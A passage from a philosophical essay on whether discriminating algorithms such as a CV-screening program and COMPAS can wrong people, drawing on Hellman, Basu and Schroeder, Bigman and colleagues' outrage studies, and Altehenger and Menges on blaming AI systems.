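The philosopher Deborah Hellman holds that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, which means roughly that it treats them as inferior. According to Reinhardt, in *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?*, treatment can be demeaning in this sense even if the discriminator doesn't intend it and the people affected don't perceive it that way, because what makes an act demeaning is its meaning in a particular society. So on this view, discrimination can be wrong without an intent to demean, although it seems to need a mind more than some other wrongs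 do because we usually think of it as the work of bigots.

Reinhardt points out that algorithms have to discriminate in the neutral sense of telling cases apart. Suppose the program that rated Ruth also marks down CVs in the typeface Garamond, because the company once happened to reject several people who used it. A man who used Garamond loses the job for a reason as silly as the one for which Ruth lost hers. But nobody has ever barred Garamond users from universities or told them they were unfit for engineering. His rating is unfair to him without demeaning him, whereas Ruth's rating repeats a familiar way of treating women as inferior. The program had no contempt for either, so on Hellman's account its state of mind can't explain the difference.

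However, public meaning can't be enough by itself. If a flood destroyed only the houses of a despised minority, their neighbours might see it as a judgement on them, but the flood wouldn't demean anyone. The meaning has to belong to someone's treatment of people. In Ruth's case this is the company's, because it uses the program to choose its engineers. The company can demean her even if all its directors admire women engineers. This resembles Kauppinen's view that an act can express an attitude that the agent doesn't have.

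On Hellman's account, therefore, a person can be wronged by being demeaned even if nobody holds them in contempt, but the account gives little reason to count the program as the wrongdoer. It also fits fairly well with the requirement that an agent be able to make moral statements through its actions in order to wrong others, provided that a company can take a moral stance through its practices.

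### Being wronged by a belief

Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder argue that people can wrong one another just by what they believe. If your friend assumes, because of where you grew up, that you stole her ring, she seems to owe you an apology, even if she never mentions the belief or acts on it. Basu and Schroeder hold that people owe an apology if and only if they have wronged someone, and conclude that her belief wrongs you. They call this doxastic wronging, from the Greek word for belief.

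In *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, Ma and Valton (2023) ask whether a machine's beliefs could wrong us too. They understand a belief as a state that disposes an agent to reason and act as though something were true. A risk score can qualify, because the system that produces it, or a larger system that relies on it, then treats the person as risky. Anyone who finds this use of "belief" too broad can call the score a belief-like state.

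Ma and Valton's main example is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. It gave a risk score of 8 to Brisha Borden, a Black woman whose record consisted of four juvenile misdemeanours, and a score of 3 to Vernon Prater, a white man who had committed two armed robberies and attempted a third. If a judge gives Borden a longer sentence because of her score, the sentence clearly wrongs her. Ma and Valton disagree about whether the score would have wronged her if nobody had ever seen it or acted on it. One finds it intuitive that it would have, and the other doesn't.

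The sceptical author seems to be right. Suppose that COMPAS calculated Borden's score and a power cut erased it a second later. She would seem to have no complaint about the calculation. She could object that a court used an unreliable program that might have cost her her freedom, but that complaint would be about the court.

Your friend's suspicion is different, even if she forgets it the next day, because you care what she thinks of you and she should have known you better. Hieronymi pointed out that other people's opinions of us matter partly because we respect them. COMPAS had no opinion of Borden in this sense, although it contained a number that worked like one. An apology from COMPAS would also be worthless to Borden, so the argument from apologies is difficult to extend to machines.

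Ma and Valton also suggest that AI systems may owe us care in forming beliefs. For example, a medical program should perhaps require more evidence to conclude that someone has cancer than that she has flu, because more depends on being right. That design would be sensible, but if the program can't owe anyone anything, its makers have the duty to build it that way, and any wrong done by neglecting that duty is theirs. Wronging someone through a belief therefore seems to require a mind in a way that demeaning discrimination does not.

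### Whether people feel less outraged at machines

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues ran eight psychology studies of how people react when a machine discriminates, most of them about a company that hired almost no women. In the basic design, everyone read the same story, but half were told that a human specialist had given women low ratings and half that an algorithm had. Participants then rated, among other things, how prejudiced the screener was and how angry, outraged and disgusted they felt.

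The table gives the main comparisons. The effect size, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two averages divided by how much individual answers typically vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| What participants rated | People analysed | Algorithm | Human | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The screener's prejudice (0–100) | 230 | 54.0 | 72.4 | 0.69 |
| Outrage at the screener's actions (0–100) | 770 | 61.1 | 73.4 | 0.42 |
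| The same, among Norwegian technology workers (1–7) | 155 | 6.16 | 6.60 | 0.34 |
| The same, in a story set at Amazon (1–7) | 783 across four versions | 5.52 | 5.85 | 0.28 |
| Outrage at the company (0–100) | 458 | 64.5 | 60.2 | No significant difference |
| The company's liability for intentional discrimination (0–100) | 225, all men | 49.1 | 66.6 | 0.61 |

People were consistently less outraged at the algorithm's actions, but usually not by much. Five further experiments, which included stories about race and age, found effects between 0.26 and 0.80. The smallest effect came from the largest sample, about 1,500 people in Britain. Two of the main studies found no significant difference in outrage until Bigman and colleagues recruited more participants, as they had preregistered. Participants' belief that the algorithm was less prejudiced statistically explained their lower outrage.

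The gap was larger among the Norwegian technology workers who said they knew more about AI, so ignorance of how algorithms work didn't explain it.

The result for the company is relevant to Ruth. Before they learned of any discrimination, participants were more outraged at a company for screening applicants with an algorithm (23.6 out of 100) than with a human specialist (11.4). Learning of discrimination then increased their outrage less if an algorithm had done the screening, so they ended up about equally outraged at the two companies. In another study, people judged a discriminating company slightly less harshly when it had used an algorithm. They also gave a company less credit for helping women when it had used one. Using an algorithm may protect a company's reputation a little, but these studies don't show that it frees the company from blame.

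In the Amazon study, some participants also learned who had written the algorithm. The algorithm did the same thing whichever company wrote it, but they were much more outraged when it came from a company known for treating women badly (5.83 out of 7) than when it came from a company run by women that treated everyone equally (4.96). The higher figure was about the same as their outrage at a prejudiced human.

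This suggests that people's outrage depends heavily on the attitudes they see behind an act, as Strawson would have predicted, but it doesn't show that the wrong depends on them too. A woman whom the algorithm unfairly rejects loses the same job whoever wrote it, and if she had a claim to fair consideration, both versions breach it. We should therefore be careful about inferring from lower outrage that a machine's victims have less of a complaint. The remaining outrage also doesn't show that people think an algorithm can wrong someone, since they may have been angry at its makers, the company, or just the result.

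The participants were also onlookers, not rejected applicants, so the studies can't show whether real applicants feel wronged. In the British sample, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a person did, while for women the difference fell just short of significance. Bigman and colleagues did not plan this comparison and treat it as a question for further research.

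The results may also change as machines become more like people. Killoran and Park cite research finding that people perceive newer AI systems as having human-like agency. When Bigman and colleagues described their algorithm as a human-like member of the hiring committee with its own tastes, people thought it more prejudiced than an algorithm described as a tool (59.8 versus 46.4 out of 100), but they were no more outraged. Bigman and colleagues suggest that human-like machines also seem easier to trust and forgive.

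Even a perfect survey couldn't settle who can wrong whom. People once put animals on trial, but that didn't make the animals guilty. Still, a theory of wronging should explain our considered reactions where it can, or else explain why they are mistaken. The studies are useful evidence of what those reactions are and how easily a detail about the programmers can change them.

### Blaming a machine that isn't to blame

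Ruth might be furious with the program itself. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue that we have some reason to blame AI systems even if none can be blameworthy. This argument is about what blaming them would do for us, whereas the one they made with Schulte about the ruthless taxi Tesber was that some systems are blameworthy in a limited sense.

Altehenger and Menges think that blaming a machine can be useful. A system that could recognise blame might learn from it. We can also use blame to discuss among ourselves what went wrong, even if the machine can't take part. If a self-driving car puts speed before safety, pedestrians can protest to show that their safety matters, whether or not the car understands them. If a robot waiter serves white customers first, blaming it can show solidarity with the customers it ignores. Altehenger and Menges doubt that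 blame could hurt a machine, but they don't think that making the guilty suffer is what makes blame valuable.

Blame also helps us manage our relationships. The owners of a large house might stop relying on a butler who neglected the staff rota. Altehenger and Menges think the owners could respond in much the same way to a program that neglected the rota to search for bargains online.

One objection to blaming machines is that it is unfair to blame someone who isn't blameworthy. Altehenger and Menges reply that such blame is unfair mainly because it hurts, so the objection doesn't apply to a machine that blame can't hurt.

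Blaming a machine can probably be useful without being unfair to it, but it is less clear that we need to blame it to get these benefits. People can stop relying on a boiler that keeps breaking down without blaming it. You could show solidarity with the ignored customers by telling them that their treatment is outrageous and complaining to the manager. On Hieronymi's account, protest has to challenge an assertion. If the car asserts nothing, the pedestrians have nothing to challenge in what it does, though they may have plenty to challenge in the conduct of the company that sells it.

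Tollon (2023) had already defended the opposite approach in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, arguing that we should take Strawson's objective attitude towards AI systems and treat them as things to manage. On this view, Ruth's anger at the program is a mistake, like anger at a car that won't start.

Killoran and Park have a more practical worry, that treating an AI system as the responsible party shields the engineers, executives and institutions behind it. The finding about liability partly supports this. Participants thought the company less liable when an algorithm had discriminated. But the question was about intentional discrimination, and they may have been right that an algorithm's mistake is weaker evidence of intent. Still, a company that wanted to avoid blame would have good reason to tell Ruth that the algorithm had made the decision.

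Altehenger and Menges accept that blaming a machine can let the real culprit escape, and that this may outweigh the reasons for blaming it. But they point out that sometimes there is no other culprit, or the culprit is absent and the victim needs support straight away. However, people rarely know which situation they are in when they first get angry. Ruth can't tell from a rejection email whether anyone tested the program, and if she decides the program is the culprit, she may never ask.

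Killoran and Park still take her anger seriously, and suggest treating blame as a clue to what went wrong. If people complain that they don't know how a system works, its makers or users have probably explained too little. If people complain that they couldn't change its decisions, the organisation may have given it too much authority. If they condemn the outcome as something that should never have happened, the organisation may need to fix the fault and also reconsider the standards by which it designed or used the system. A company that received a hundred angry emails about its algorithm would then have to work out which of its own decisions had led to the complaints.
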